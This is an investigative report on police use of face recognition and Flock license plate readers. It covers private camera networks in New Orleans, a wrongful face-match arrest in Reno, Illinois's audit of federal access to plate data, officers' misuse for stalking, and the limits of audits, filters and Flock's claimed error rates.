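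Lagarde says his system is more accountable than a government one because the people who host the cameras can unplug them if he betrays their trust. But the hosts wanted a camera, and the people whose faces the system scans have no such control. Public records laws also do not cover Project NOLA.

### What the system has to its credit

Kirkpatrick does not oppose live face recognition. "We have seen the benefit of a real-time immediate alert," she told a council committee in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. Supporters point to the truck attack on Bourbon Street on New Year's Day 2025, which killed 14 people, and to the escape of ten inmates from the city jail that May. The Post found that the cameras were useful in both cases, and Kirkpatrick said her department used face recognition to identify one of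 the inmates on the day of the escape.

These successes don't show how much daily scanning adds. Police could search for ten named fugitives under a narrow emergency rule. The former New York police commissioner William Bratton oversaw an independent report on the New Year's attack. It advised the city to explore drones and better threat prediction but did not recommend face recognition. Lagarde's 34 arrests far exceed the single arrest from official searches, but nobody knows how many of those arrests police would have made anyway.

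### The pause and the withdrawn ordinance

The Post began asking for records in February 2025. On April 8, after a police captain flagged the alerts as a possible problem, Kirkpatrick told Lagarde by email to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. The Post published its investigation in May. Kirkpatrick promised a formal review of how many officers had used the alerts, how many arrests had followed, how often the matches had been wrong and whether police had broken the ordinance.

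Meanwhile Barnes wrote a new ordinance, which The Washington Post's *New Orleans pushes to legalize police use of ‘facial surveillance’* (2025) described in June. It would have let police use live face recognition to find people with warrants, missing people and suspects in serious crimes. It would also have required reports on the software's accuracy and a formal data-sharing agreement before Project NOLA could resume its automated alerts. Barnes hoped to finish the review before the council voted.

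The council postponed the vote several times, and the sponsor, Oliver Thomas, withdrew the proposal in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the plan needed further study, including of a new state law related to federal immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Kirkpatrick's alternative, a city-owned network, stalled over a similar concern. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public that no city ordinance could protect people if the state or federal government decided to take over the system.

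Later accounts of Barnes's review by Axios, Michigan Public and Stanley mention no findings, and the records needed for a full count may not exist. Matthew Wollenweber, a security engineer who has requested thousands of pages from the department, wrote that the department claimed to have no records of using face recognition (Wollenweber (2025), in *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5000 cameras*). He later filed a complaint against officers who had sent photographs to Project NOLA. Stanley reports that the department dismissed the complaint, saying these requests were not a "use" of the technology.

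### Alerts by another route

Kirkpatrick's order stopped the automatic alerts to officers' phones, but Project NOLA's staff still received alerts and passed the locations of wanted people to police by phone, text and email. In December 2025 Lagarde was still sending the department what he called "unsolicited" tips. He also ran searches for state and federal police, who are not bound by the city's ordinance.

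Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that New Orleans officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. One officer wanted footage of a man already in custody, showing him with a particular bag before the robbery. On November 5 Lagarde told a detective that Kirkpatrick had visited his office the day before, that he expected to be able to "switch PN back on" for the police soon, and that he had already reactivated the detective's account. Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop using the system. The records he received end that month, so they don't show whether officers kept sending photographs in 2026. Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* reports that Project NOLA was still running its cameras in summer 2026.

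The New Orleans Police Department has also posted a draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, for public comment. It would let police use face recognition to locate people with arrest warrants, among others, normally with a lieutenant's written approval. Officers would have to log every request and every use, including those through "any outside entity," which would close the gap that Project NOLA exposed. Like Detroit's settlement, the draft bars arrests based only on a face match and a lineup. But a department policy cannot override the council's 2022 ordinance, which remains in force.

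### Reno: a casino's match and an officer's word

In New Orleans the private operator worked closely with police, but a private face recognition match can also reach an officer through an ordinary call for service. On September 17, 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, told police that a man it had barred months earlier for sleeping there had returned. Its face recognition software had wrongly matched Jason Killinger to the barred man.

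Officer Richard Jager conceded in body camera footage that Killinger might have a "doppelgänger," but said the software had rated him a 100 percent match, as quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. Such a figure is a similarity score, not the probability that two pictures show the same person. Killinger had several identity documents in his own name, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Jager still arrested him for trespassing, and Killinger was held for about four hours, This Is Reno (2026) reported.

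Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, at first sued only the officer (*Complaint*, 2026). Jager then testified that he had no training in face recognition, and that Reno police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. His testimony let Killinger argue that the city had failed to train its officers, the same argument Lipps is making against Fargo. In March 2026 Judge Miranda Du allowed him to add Reno as a defendant. By October the city's liability depended on training, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. Jager has since taken a course and says he would decide differently.

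### Who owed the wrong man a duty

In both cities, the Constitution requires an arresting officer to have probable cause, whoever supplied the match. Reno is accused of giving officers no adequate policy or training while they relied on businesses' matches. New Orleans had a detailed policy, which gives it a defense that Reno lacks. A person wrongly arrested there would probably have to show that the department knew officers were going around the policy and let them. The Wollenweber emails would help show this.

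The private operators are harder to hold liable. Peppermill had reported Killinger, a customer on its own premises, and settled with him before trial. Project NOLA has no customer relationship with someone walking down Bourbon Street. A plaintiff could argue that it acted jointly with police and so took on their constitutional duties, but would have to prove how closely they worked together on the particular arrest. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, likened the New Orleans arrangement to a "shell game," because surveillance by private parties may escape the limits that bind police.

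The officer also told Killinger about the software on the spot, an advantage few people arrested in New Orleans had. Danny Engelberg, the chief public defender in New Orleans, says Project NOLA has no obligation to hand over its matches, even when they could be critical evidence. If a detective had asked Project NOLA for a search, a Louisiana court that followed the New Jersey court's reasoning in Arteaga's case could count Project NOLA as part of the prosecution team. But the defendant would first have to find out about the search.

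## Illinois: a state audit of who could search Flock Safety's cameras

Since January 2024, an Illinois law on license plate readers has barred anyone who runs the cameras from sharing their records with other states or localities for abortion or immigration enforcement. In 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office administers the law, audited Flock Safety's data sharing and found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had access to Illinois cameras.

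### One search, thousands of networks

Flock advertises more than 120,000 cameras, according to *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. That figure looks sound, since *Flock's Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, which campaigns against the cameras, reports 123,638 in service. Researchers estimate that Illinois has more than 5,300 license plate cameras (Jackson, *How many Flock cameras are in Illinois?*, 2026). More than 3,900 agencies ran over 12 million searches between December 2024 and October 2025, according to Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*, which summarizes work by the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

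Each customer's cameras form a network, and the customer chooses who else may search it. According to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a department can keep its records to itself, share them with agencies it picks one by one, or open them to every police agency within a certain distance, in its state, or nationwide. Businesses such as Home Depot and Lowe's can also let police search their cameras.

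Under the nationwide option, a department that wants to search other states' cameras must open its own, which gives even a small town a strong reason to share. Flock said in August 2025 that 75 percent of its police customers had joined, according to a letter by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon described in *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network*.

To run a search, an officer enters a plate or a vehicle description, a time range and a reason. The software then checks every network open to that officer's agency. The other departments don't have to approve the search, but it appears in their monthly audit logs. Each entry shows who searched, when and why, along with the plate and the number of networks and cameras searched, but not the results.

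Flock says that its customers own their data and choose how to use it within local law, and that it builds the Illinois limits into its product and customer agreements. But the records are stored in Flock's central database, and Flock's software controls which accounts can open them, so departments depend on the company to carry out their choices.

### What Illinois banned

The 2023 law expanded a 2020 act that promoted plate readers as a way to investigate expressway shootings, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). The 2023 law, in the Illinois General Assembly's *User of automated license plate readers; prohibitions*, applies to police and to any private owner or operator whose cameras supply data to police. It bars them from sharing plate records with a state or local jurisdiction to help enforce a law that interferes with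 reproductive health care or permits detaining someone because of immigration status.

Illinois agencies also may not share records with an out-of-state police agency unless it declares in writing that it will not use them for those purposes. The law sets no penalty for breaking any of these rules.

### The search from Texas

On May 9, 2025, an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's network for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female." The search covered 6,809 networks and 83,345 cameras, roughly every camera Flock had at the time. Some of the cameras were in Mount Prospect, a suburb of Chicago, according to The Daily Illini's *Texas police illegally accessed Illinois license plate data* (2025).

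Giannoulias called the search illegal. Flock Safety (2025) replied that the woman's family had reported her missing and feared she was hurt, that she was found safe in Dallas, and that the sheriff's office had never investigated her for a crime. If so, the search may not have broken the Illinois law, which restricts sharing based on its purpose. But the University of Washington report cites later reporting that law enforcement had considered charging her with a crime.

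The Texas case was not isolated. Reason reported that the news site 404 Media had obtained the audit log of the police in Danville, Illinois, which showed more than 4,000 immigration-related searches between June 2024 and May 2025. Flock then reviewed the agencies with access to Illinois records and cut off 47 that had repeatedly entered search reasons Illinois law forbids. All 47 had already made the written declaration that they would follow the law, which is its main safeguard against misuse by other states.

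In June 2025 Flock also took Illinois, California and Virginia out of its nationwide search, according to 404 Media's *Flock Removes States From National Lookup Tool*.

### Twelve agencies and a pilot program

Giannoulias announced in June that his office would audit data sharing by a sample of 12 local police agencies. He reported the result in late August in a release carried by Citizen Newspaper Group, *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. The audit found that Flock lacked proper safeguards for data sharing and had been running a pilot program with CBP that Flock's leadership did not know about. Giannoulias ordered the company to shut off CBP's access, and Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide.

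Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had "communicated poorly" and had not created separate permissions for federal users. The software could not reliably treat a border agency differently from a town's police department. Flock has since put federal users in a separate category, which it uses to exclude them from automatic sharing.

Besides CBP, Homeland Security Investigations, the Secret Service and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service had access, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers call for FTC probe into Flock Safety*. Flock said that CBP had sent departments individual requests to share and that many had accepted. 404 Media found that CBP could in practice search the same roughly 80,000 cameras as any agency in the nationwide network.

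Flock disputed Giannoulias's legal conclusion, and the wording of the law gives it an argument. The ban covers sharing with "any state or local jurisdiction," and CBP is federal. The declaration rule covers out-of-state law enforcement agencies, but the law defines these as agencies that enforce state, county or municipal laws. The purpose of the searches also matters, and WSB-TV reported that Giannoulias did not say CBP had been seeking immigration information. Flock replied in the Illinois Times that CBP might have been investigating human trafficking.

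A week or so later, his office found that CBP could also see plate records from Forest Park, a village just west of Chicago. According to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*, the village's police had themselves given CBP access through a system made by Motorola Solutions, a Flock competitor. Motorola helped the village shut off that access. A town that dropped Flock for another vendor could therefore end up with the same problem.

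### What the audit could see

The audit sampled only 12 agencies, and Giannoulias's office would not discuss them, citing a continuing investigation, according to WJBC. Adams (2025), in *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*, counted about 90 Illinois police departments confirmed to use Flock and more than 461 public bodies and railroads in the state with access to its data.

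Adams also found 14 Illinois agencies that published lists of the agencies they shared records with. Together, the 14 had opened their records to 551 agencies outside the state, including a US Air Force base and the Postal Inspection Service. An auditor can check these lists against the written declarations and, with access to the logs, find searches whose stated reason is "immigration." Neither the lists nor the logs show what an officer was really looking for, what the search returned, or whom the officer told.

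The state did not fine Flock. The Secretary of State's office said it was investigating and had been in talks with the attorney general, but the law has no penalty clause, so the office had little to threaten the company with. The financial pressure came from towns. Evanston and Oak Park ended their contracts, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. Flock later put cameras back up in Evanston, and the city covered them up.

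Other places kept the cameras, including Springfield, whose Flock page listed 135. Chicago police ran more than 23,000 Flock searches in three months, and the mayor's office has faced questions about undisclosed payments, as Kwon (2026) reported in *Chicago mayor's office responds to questions over CPD’s Flock database access*. Riverside's trustees voted 4 to 2 in October 2026 not to renew the contract, although police credited plate readers with helping to solve 57 cases since 2024.

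### Ways around a ban

The most detailed evidence comes from Washington State, where a 2019 sanctuary law, Keep Washington Working, restricts local help with civil immigration enforcement. University of Washington researchers asked 48 police agencies that used Flock for their audit logs and sharing settings, and reviewed records from 35. They then checked which agencies had searched each department's cameras against those it had agreed to share with.

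At least eight agencies had shared camera access directly with the Border Patrol, part of CBP, at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also searched the cameras of at least ten other police departments that had not explicitly authorized it. Its agents ran thousands of searches between May and August, giving reasons such as "immigration," "USBP" and "investigation." The researchers could not tell whether Flock's pilot had given the Border Patrol access or the departments had turned on nationwide sharing without realizing what it covered.

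A local officer can also run a search on behalf of a federal agent, who then needs no account. On May 23, 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). In June, federal agents wrote to email lists of police officers asking for Flock searches, and officers from several departments in western Washington ran them.

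Florida has made this kind of help official. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* draws on the January 2026 audit log of Ball State University in Indiana, which a journalist obtained through a records request. The log shows 38 immigration searches by Florida's fish and wildlife police, each covering more than 5,000 networks. Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers in 287(g), a federal program that gives local police some immigration powers. Florida law allowed them to do this work, but the towns whose cameras they used had probably never considered it.

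New York shows how much oversight of these searches depends on officers giving honest reasons for them. *Flock Favors*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy groups S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF, examined the reasons New York police gave. Police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga had openly searched on ICE's behalf. The groups suspect three more agencies, including the State Police, of hiding immigration searches behind generic labels, though a vague label alone doesn't prove this. New York has banned such cooperation with ICE since August 25, 2026, but the state office that enforces the ban can act only on searches it can recognize as violations.

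Hotlists can also flag a plate without anyone running a search. The FBI data that departments load into them include a file of immigration violators, so a plate number in that file can set off a local alert. Because nobody has to type a reason, a filter that checks search reasons cannot catch these alerts. Whether federal agents learn of an alert depends on what the officer who receives it does next.

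Federal agencies may not need a workaround. Chad Marlow, an ACLU lawyer, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that Illinois law would matter little if ICE arrived with a judicial warrant or an administrative subpoena (Reed 2026, *Congress probes Flock; Illinois immigration surveillance law may be moot*). An agency issues an administrative subpoena itself, without a judge. Still, either one is a formal demand that a town can record and contest, unlike a favor asked of an officer.

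### The filter and "hehehe"

On June 12, 2025, Flock introduced a search filter that hides cameras when an officer's stated reason suggests a forbidden purpose. A month later, the company promised that the filter "blocks any search that appears to violate Illinois law before it happens" (Flock Safety, 2025).

Officers soon got past the requirement to give a reason for a search by entering "investigation," or even "hehehe," according to the ACLU's *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. The drop-down list that Flock later introduced prevents nonsense entries, but an officer can still pick a false reason from it. Flock made a case code compulsory in August 2026, but the code helps only if somebody checks it against a real case.

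The filter also hides some searches that auditors would want to see. Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* (2025) says the platform does not store or log prohibited queries. If an officer enters "immigration," notices that Illinois is missing from the results, and tries again with "investigation," the Illinois log would show only the second search, which looks routine.

Some searches have gone through even when the stated reason was immigration. Gadget Review's *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards* counts 163 immigration-related searches of Cleveland's cameras in the month to January 27, 2026, weeks after the city had supposedly turned its filter on. Some of the entries named ICE. An analyst from the federal firearms agency, ATF, searched Illinois plate records through the Flock system of the police in Richmond, Virginia, with "ICE" in the query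 field. *Flock coverage roundup* (Miller, 2026) quotes a *Washington Post* account of the case. The analyst's two searches may date from before the filter, but they show how a federal employee can appear in the system as a local user.

Riverside's log contained reasons for searches such as "LMAO," texting slang for laughter. The village's safety director said police used their auditing process to correct the problems immediately after residents pointed them out. A town without such residents might have missed the problems.

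### Does the customer control sharing?

Langley responded to the complaints in June 2025 by saying that sharing is "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." Departments do choose whom they share with. Olympia and Mount Vernon in Washington shared only with agencies in their own state, and their logs for the first seven months of 2025 contain no Border Patrol searches and no searches marked as immigration work. But the Border Patrol searched Renton's cameras even though Renton's sharing report also listed no federal or out-of-state agencies.

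Mountain View, California, is a stronger counterexample. Its police discovered in early 2026 that Flock had turned on a nationwide setting that gave federal agencies access, according to the City of Berkeley (2026). A statewide setting had also been on for 29 of the city's 30 cameras since they were installed, and more than 250 California agencies had used it to run about 600,000 searches. The police chief shut the cameras down, and the council ended the contract.

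| Access | Who opened it | What local police knew |
|---|---|---|
| CBP, Illinois | Flock, through its pilot | Not public |
| CBP, Forest Park | The village's police, through Motorola's system | They had given the access |
| Border Patrol, eight Washington agencies | The agencies' own settings | Police in Auburn and Lakewood did not know of the searches |
| Border Patrol, ten other Washington departments | Flock's pilot or the nationwide setting | Police in Renton did not know of the searches |
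| Other agencies, Mountain View | Flock, by Berkeley's account | Police found out after more than a year |

The statements from Renton, Auburn and Lakewood come from Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Local choice explains the access in Forest Park and, at least on paper, in the eight Washington agencies, but not in Illinois or Mountain View. Flock can also limit sharing centrally, as it did when it removed three states from its nationwide search and cut 47 agencies off from Illinois records.

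The company takes less responsibility for how people use the system. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said Flock had acknowledged in a letter that it does very little to oversee searches and relies on its customers to monitor their own use. Many of them were not doing so. Sedro-Woolley, Washington, told the university's researchers that it had no audit reports to release because it had never run any.

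A bill before Illinois legislators, the ACLU of Illinois' *HB 5151*, would set statewide rules for when and how police may use plate readers. The ACLU argues that the state still has no general standards for them. Deleting records sooner would limit every kind of access to past records, including by subpoena, because nobody can search a deleted record. Flock cut its standard retention period from a month to a week in August 2026, but a department can still choose a longer one where its state allows it.

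## Police officers' personal misuse of license plate readers, and how audits find it

Illinois audited which outside agencies could search its cameras, but officers can also misuse their own department's cameras. Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter about 600 times, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). He texted Bakely about her trips to the grocery store or the doctor, sometimes within minutes. She took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for a tracker. In July 2024 he told her he had used Flock but said he had looked only once, and she believed him.

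Bakely found the real number on Have I Been Flocked, a website that compiles search logs police have released under public records laws. A judge denied her a restraining order in August 2025 for lack of evidence. State agents arrested Steffman three months later on charges that included stalking and misuse of a plate reader. He died in April 2026, before trial.

### Two counts of misuse

By August 2026 the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorized purposes. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Forty-six cases involved Flock's system. Within about a week the paper had confirmed more than a dozen additional cases.

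The Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, keeps a longer list of incidents. The list had more than 140 when it launched on August 12, according to the firm's *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). By December, the firm's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) listed 279 (ALPR stands for automated license plate reader). The firm links each incident to a source, usually a news report or document, and asks the public to send in any it has missed.

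The two totals measure different things. The firm's total covers stalking, non-law-enforcement use, error and other misuse, so it includes misread plates and even the Illinois audit. The firm also lists each officer separately, so the five officers whom police in Albany, Georgia, fired in July 2026 take up five rows.

Both counts depend on publicity. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reported in late August that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database were in Georgia. Georgia's large share may reflect its enforcement more than its officers' conduct, because misuse is a crime there and the state's investigators announce their arrests.

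Some of the alleged misuse was so frequent that any check should have caught it. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly searched for his ex-girlfriend and other people he knew more than 10,000 times. Other officers allegedly had motives besides romance. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested a colleague accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car at a drug suspect's request.

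### San Jose and Bibb County

In San Jose, California, a police officer used his personal phone to open the department's Flock system, located a vehicle and sent the information to his cousin, a suspect in a domestic violence case. The cousin then tracked down his accuser, according to Putman's *Calif. officer fired for giving ALPR location data to domestic violence suspect* (2026). The department fired the officer, ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026) reported in September.

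Prosecutors did not charge the San Jose officer, who had passed a location to someone else. Lartey (2026), in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*, attributes this at least partly to a gap in California law, whose rules on unauthorized searches do not cover plate reader data. The state has more grounds to prosecute an officer who stalks someone himself. A jury convicted Alexander Vanny, a former California deputy, on ten counts that included stalking and unauthorized access to electronic data, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

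In August 2026 the sheriff's office in Bibb County, Georgia, said that Flock's auditing software had flagged three separate searches. The office cut off the three deputies' access and opened an internal investigation. About a week later officers arrested all three on charges of stalking, violating their oaths of office and "prohibited use of a traffic control device," according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Each had allegedly monitored someone they had a personal relationship with at the time. The deputies resigned.

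It was unclear whether any of those people knew about the searches. If they did not, no complaint would have exposed the searches, and older methods would probably have missed what the software found. Flock's software might not have found the San Jose search, however, because it looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one plate, and locating a car for a relative may take only one search.

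Before Flock offered this software, departments found few cases themselves. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* looked at dozens of stalking cases and found that most came to light only after victims reported the officers, usually as part of a broader complaint. Reporters uncovered others, including one in Pinellas County, Florida, where unusual patterns they noticed in audit data led to the arrest of a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date.

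### What a supervisor can see in the log

Flock's audit log lists each search and its stated reason, but not what the officer found. A supervisor who audits the log by hand would typically pick some of a month's entries and compare each with a case file or call record.

Random sampling is a weak way to find a stalker. Suppose a department runs 2,000 searches in a month, 40 of them by an officer looking up his ex-wife, and the supervisor checks 50 at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40 is

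1 − (1 − 40/2,000)^50 = 64 percent.

If the officer looks her up only five times, the chance falls to about 12 percent. Even when the sample includes an improper search, the supervisor must still recognize it as improper. Sorting the whole log by plate works better, because 40 searches for one car stand out whatever reason the officer typed. The Pinellas reporters and Flock's software did roughly that.

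When officers can type any reason for a search, misuse is much harder to recognize. A search marked "investigation" may concern a murder or an officer's girlfriend, and a supervisor can't use that word to find a matching case file. An activist group in Joplin, Missouri, told the Post that 85 percent of the searches in the city's log had a one-word reason and that less than 3 percent were linked to a criminal case. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons ("cj," "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. The Institute for Justice found that one officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed. An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted searching for his then-girlfriend's car and labeling the searches "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

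Searching the log for suspicious words also misses most possible violations. In Tiburon, California, a local newspaper, *The Ark*, audited searches of the town's plate records from July through December and found 16,029 that may have broken state law. The police department's keywords would have missed nearly 97 percent of them, according to Local News Matters.

Internal audits may miss misuse by officers who oversee investigations or use a colleague's login. Steffman ran the department responsible for investigating him. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective with tracking someone through Flock. His alleged misuse came to light after his superiors assigned him to investigate another officer for the same thing. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to look up his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so the searches would have been logged under the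 colleague's name.

### Flock's August 2026 changes

On August 13, about a week after the Post's investigation, Flock's chief executive announced new controls in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). The main one is Audit Assistance, the software that flagged the Bibb County searches. It alerts a department's administrator to patterns such as many searches for the same plate or bursts of activity in the middle of the night. Flock had offered it as an option since April, but police customers must now adopt it and require a case code for each search. An officer can skip the code in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review.

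Langley also promised an automatic lockout. If a pattern of searches met Flock's criteria for abnormal behavior, the system would suspend the officer's access until an administrator had reviewed the searches. Flock shortened its default retention period to seven days, but added an "Evidence Mode" that lets detectives keep particular records longer.

Most of these changes had not reached every customer by early December.

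| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of search reasons | In use by September |
| Seven-day retention | Default for new customers; existing customers must opt in |
| Audit Assistance | Compulsory by the end of December; about a third of agencies used it in August |
| Case codes | Compulsory by the end of December |
| Automatic lockout | Still in development in late September |

TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (2026), the source of the September details, also reports that Flock lets an agency keep data for up to a year if an elected official or governing body approves. About 3 percent of Flock's police customers keep data for more than 30 days.

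The ACLU (2026) published objections the same day. It called the shorter retention period a possible step in the right direction, although it recommends 48 hours. It was concerned that Evidence Mode could keep records of the movements of many people whom police do not suspect of anything, if the software preserves everything that a search returns. Langley describes the feature as preserving "specific" data for an active investigation, which would be much narrower. How much data it preserves depends on how Flock has built it.

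Keeping data for only seven days would also do little to stop a stalker who searches often. Steffman sometimes searched for Bakely dozens of times a week, so he would have seen nearly all the same trips. The shorter period mostly protects people from an officer who becomes curious about their past movements.

The ACLU's argument against requiring case codes was less convincing, because auditors can check a code against a real case file, which they can't do with the word "investigation." The ACLU argued that an optional measure that didn't work would not work better if it were compulsory, and pointed out that officers had already evaded the requirement to give a reason. But Jay Stanley, an ACLU analyst, had told the Post that requiring a case number would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-run department. An officer could still enter the number of an unrelated real case, so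 the department has to check that the plate is connected to that case.

Audit Assistance has a better record than Flock's earlier safeguards. Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) reports that Audit Assistance exposed searches by four police officers and two civilian employees in Savannah, Georgia, whom the department fired in August. Flock says the software also flagged the misconduct in Albany. The company will not publish the software's criteria because it says this would help officers avoid detection. That is a fair reason to keep the criteria from users, but an independent evaluator could do the testing the ACLU has asked for without publishing them.

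The lockout has a more basic weakness, because in some towns the Flock administrator is the police chief. The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* notes that some chiefs have lost their jobs or faced charges over misuse. Langley told the paper he hoped mayors and city managers would push for regular audits or outside supervision, but Flock's announcement did not require either.

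### What the number of officers caught can show

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the known cases of misuse "an infinitesimally small number" and credited Flock with catching the officers involved. Flock says it has 140,000 active users, so the Post's 46 Flock cases amount to about one case per 3,000 users.

But that is the share of users who were caught. The ACLU argues that nobody knows whether Flock's tools and the departments catch 95 percent of violators or 5 percent. The true number is the number caught divided by the share detected:

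46 ÷ 0.95 = 48 officers, or about 1 in 2,900 users, and

46 ÷ 0.05 = 920 officers, or about 1 in 150.

More arrests could mean more misuse or better detection, and the 46 cases are consistent with either. Better detection probably explains much of the jump in cases since the spring of 2026. Flock told Senator Josh Hawley that it keeps no single count of confirmed misuse. An outside auditor could estimate the share of misuse that is detected by taking a random sample of officers, checking every search they made in a month against case files, and counting how many of the improper searches Audit Assistance had already flagged. The auditor would need search logs from Flock and case files from its customers.

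### "Fewer than 9" errors per million alerts

In his August statement, Langley also defended the accuracy of Flock's cameras, after what he called a recent story about the wrongful traffic stop of an auto journalist, whom he did not name. The Institute for Justice lists two such stops in June 2026, both involving Range Rover test vehicles whose plates had been misread. Police in Scotts Bluff, Nebraska, pulled over Tim Esterdahl. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked another writer for days before detaining him and his wife in a store parking lot.

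Flock's safeguards, Langley wrote, result in "fewer than 9 human-reported errors for every 1 million alerts." The important words are "human-reported." An officer who sees that the plate on the road does not match the alert may simply drive on without telling Flock. If people report only one error in a hundred, the real figure is

9 × 100 = 900 errors per million alerts.

If they report one error in a thousand, there are 9,000 errors. Flock has not published the reporting rate, so the claim gives only a minimum number of errors.

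Local figures are far worse than Flock's claimed error rate. Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) reports that Flock sent police in Roseville, California, 1,427 alerts over two years, and that the cameras had misread the plate in 71 percent of them, or about 1,000. At Flock's claimed rate, 1,427 alerts would contain about 0.01 errors. The Roseville entry dates from January 2023, and Flock says it retrains its software weekly, so today's cameras may do better, but an improvement large enough to match its claim would need evidence.

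Oak Park, Illinois, published regular reports on its Flock alerts before it ended its contract in 2025. In a typical period, police released the driver because of a data problem in a third or more of the traffic stops that followed an alert. In each of these stops, the error had got past the officer who was supposed to check the alert.

Better cameras would solve only part of the problem. The Institute for Justice reviewed 27 wrongful stops and arrests since 2018 and blamed machine errors for about a third. In the rest, people had entered the wrong information or misinterpreted the data. Police pointed guns at the innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the cases. In August 2026, police in Brookfield, Wisconsin, stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint on an interstate. She said it was the second time that week. The camera had presumably read her plate correctly, but Milwaukee police had not removed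 an old alert linking her vehicle to a homicide.

People have also been jailed when no plate was misread. A woman from Volusia County, Florida, spent 13 days in jail after a Flock camera recorded her car near a fatal crash and officers mistook it for a similar vehicle. She testified at Hawley's Senate hearing in September.

### What state law requires

The Post reported that thirteen states require police to audit their use of plate readers, citing the Policing Project at New York University, and that at least eight have made misuse a crime. No federal law governs how police use the readers.

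| Place | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Washington State | Law, 2026 (SB 6002) | Limits how long police may keep plate data, generally to 21 days; exempts the data from public records requests |
| Missouri | Executive order, September 2026 | Monthly audits, a "legitimate purpose" for each search, deletion within 30 days unless tied to an active investigation |
| Georgia | Law | Misuse is a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature" |
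| California | Law | Limits sharing, but the criminal law on unauthorized searches does not cover plate data |
| Wyoming | Proposal | Deletion within three minutes unless the plate is relevant to an investigation or a violation; cameras may record only the plate |
| Pennsylvania | Proposal | Audit trails, civil penalties, and a right for victims to sue |
| Congress | Republican proposals | One would bar state and local police from buying readers with federal money; another would restrict federal agencies' own use |

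Missouri's audits would help most with misuse that shows up in a log, but the order carries no criminal penalty. Governor Mike Kehoe has asked legislators to turn it into law with "very serious consequences." The lack of a penalty mattered in Idaho, where Jerome County Sheriff George Oppedyk repeatedly searched for his wife's car and said he was testing the system's reliability. The attorney general said he could not prosecute because Idaho does not treat plate reader misuse as a crime in itself. Oppedyk left office two years early.

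Wyoming's proposal would delete most records almost immediately, which would have prevented most of what Steffman did. It would also stop detectives from looking up which cars had passed a crime scene an hour earlier, one of the main reasons police buy the cameras. The proposal would not end live tracking through hotlists. A deputy in the Florida Keys allegedly added an actress to a plate reader's hotlist and then sped off to pull her over, nearly causing a head-on crash.

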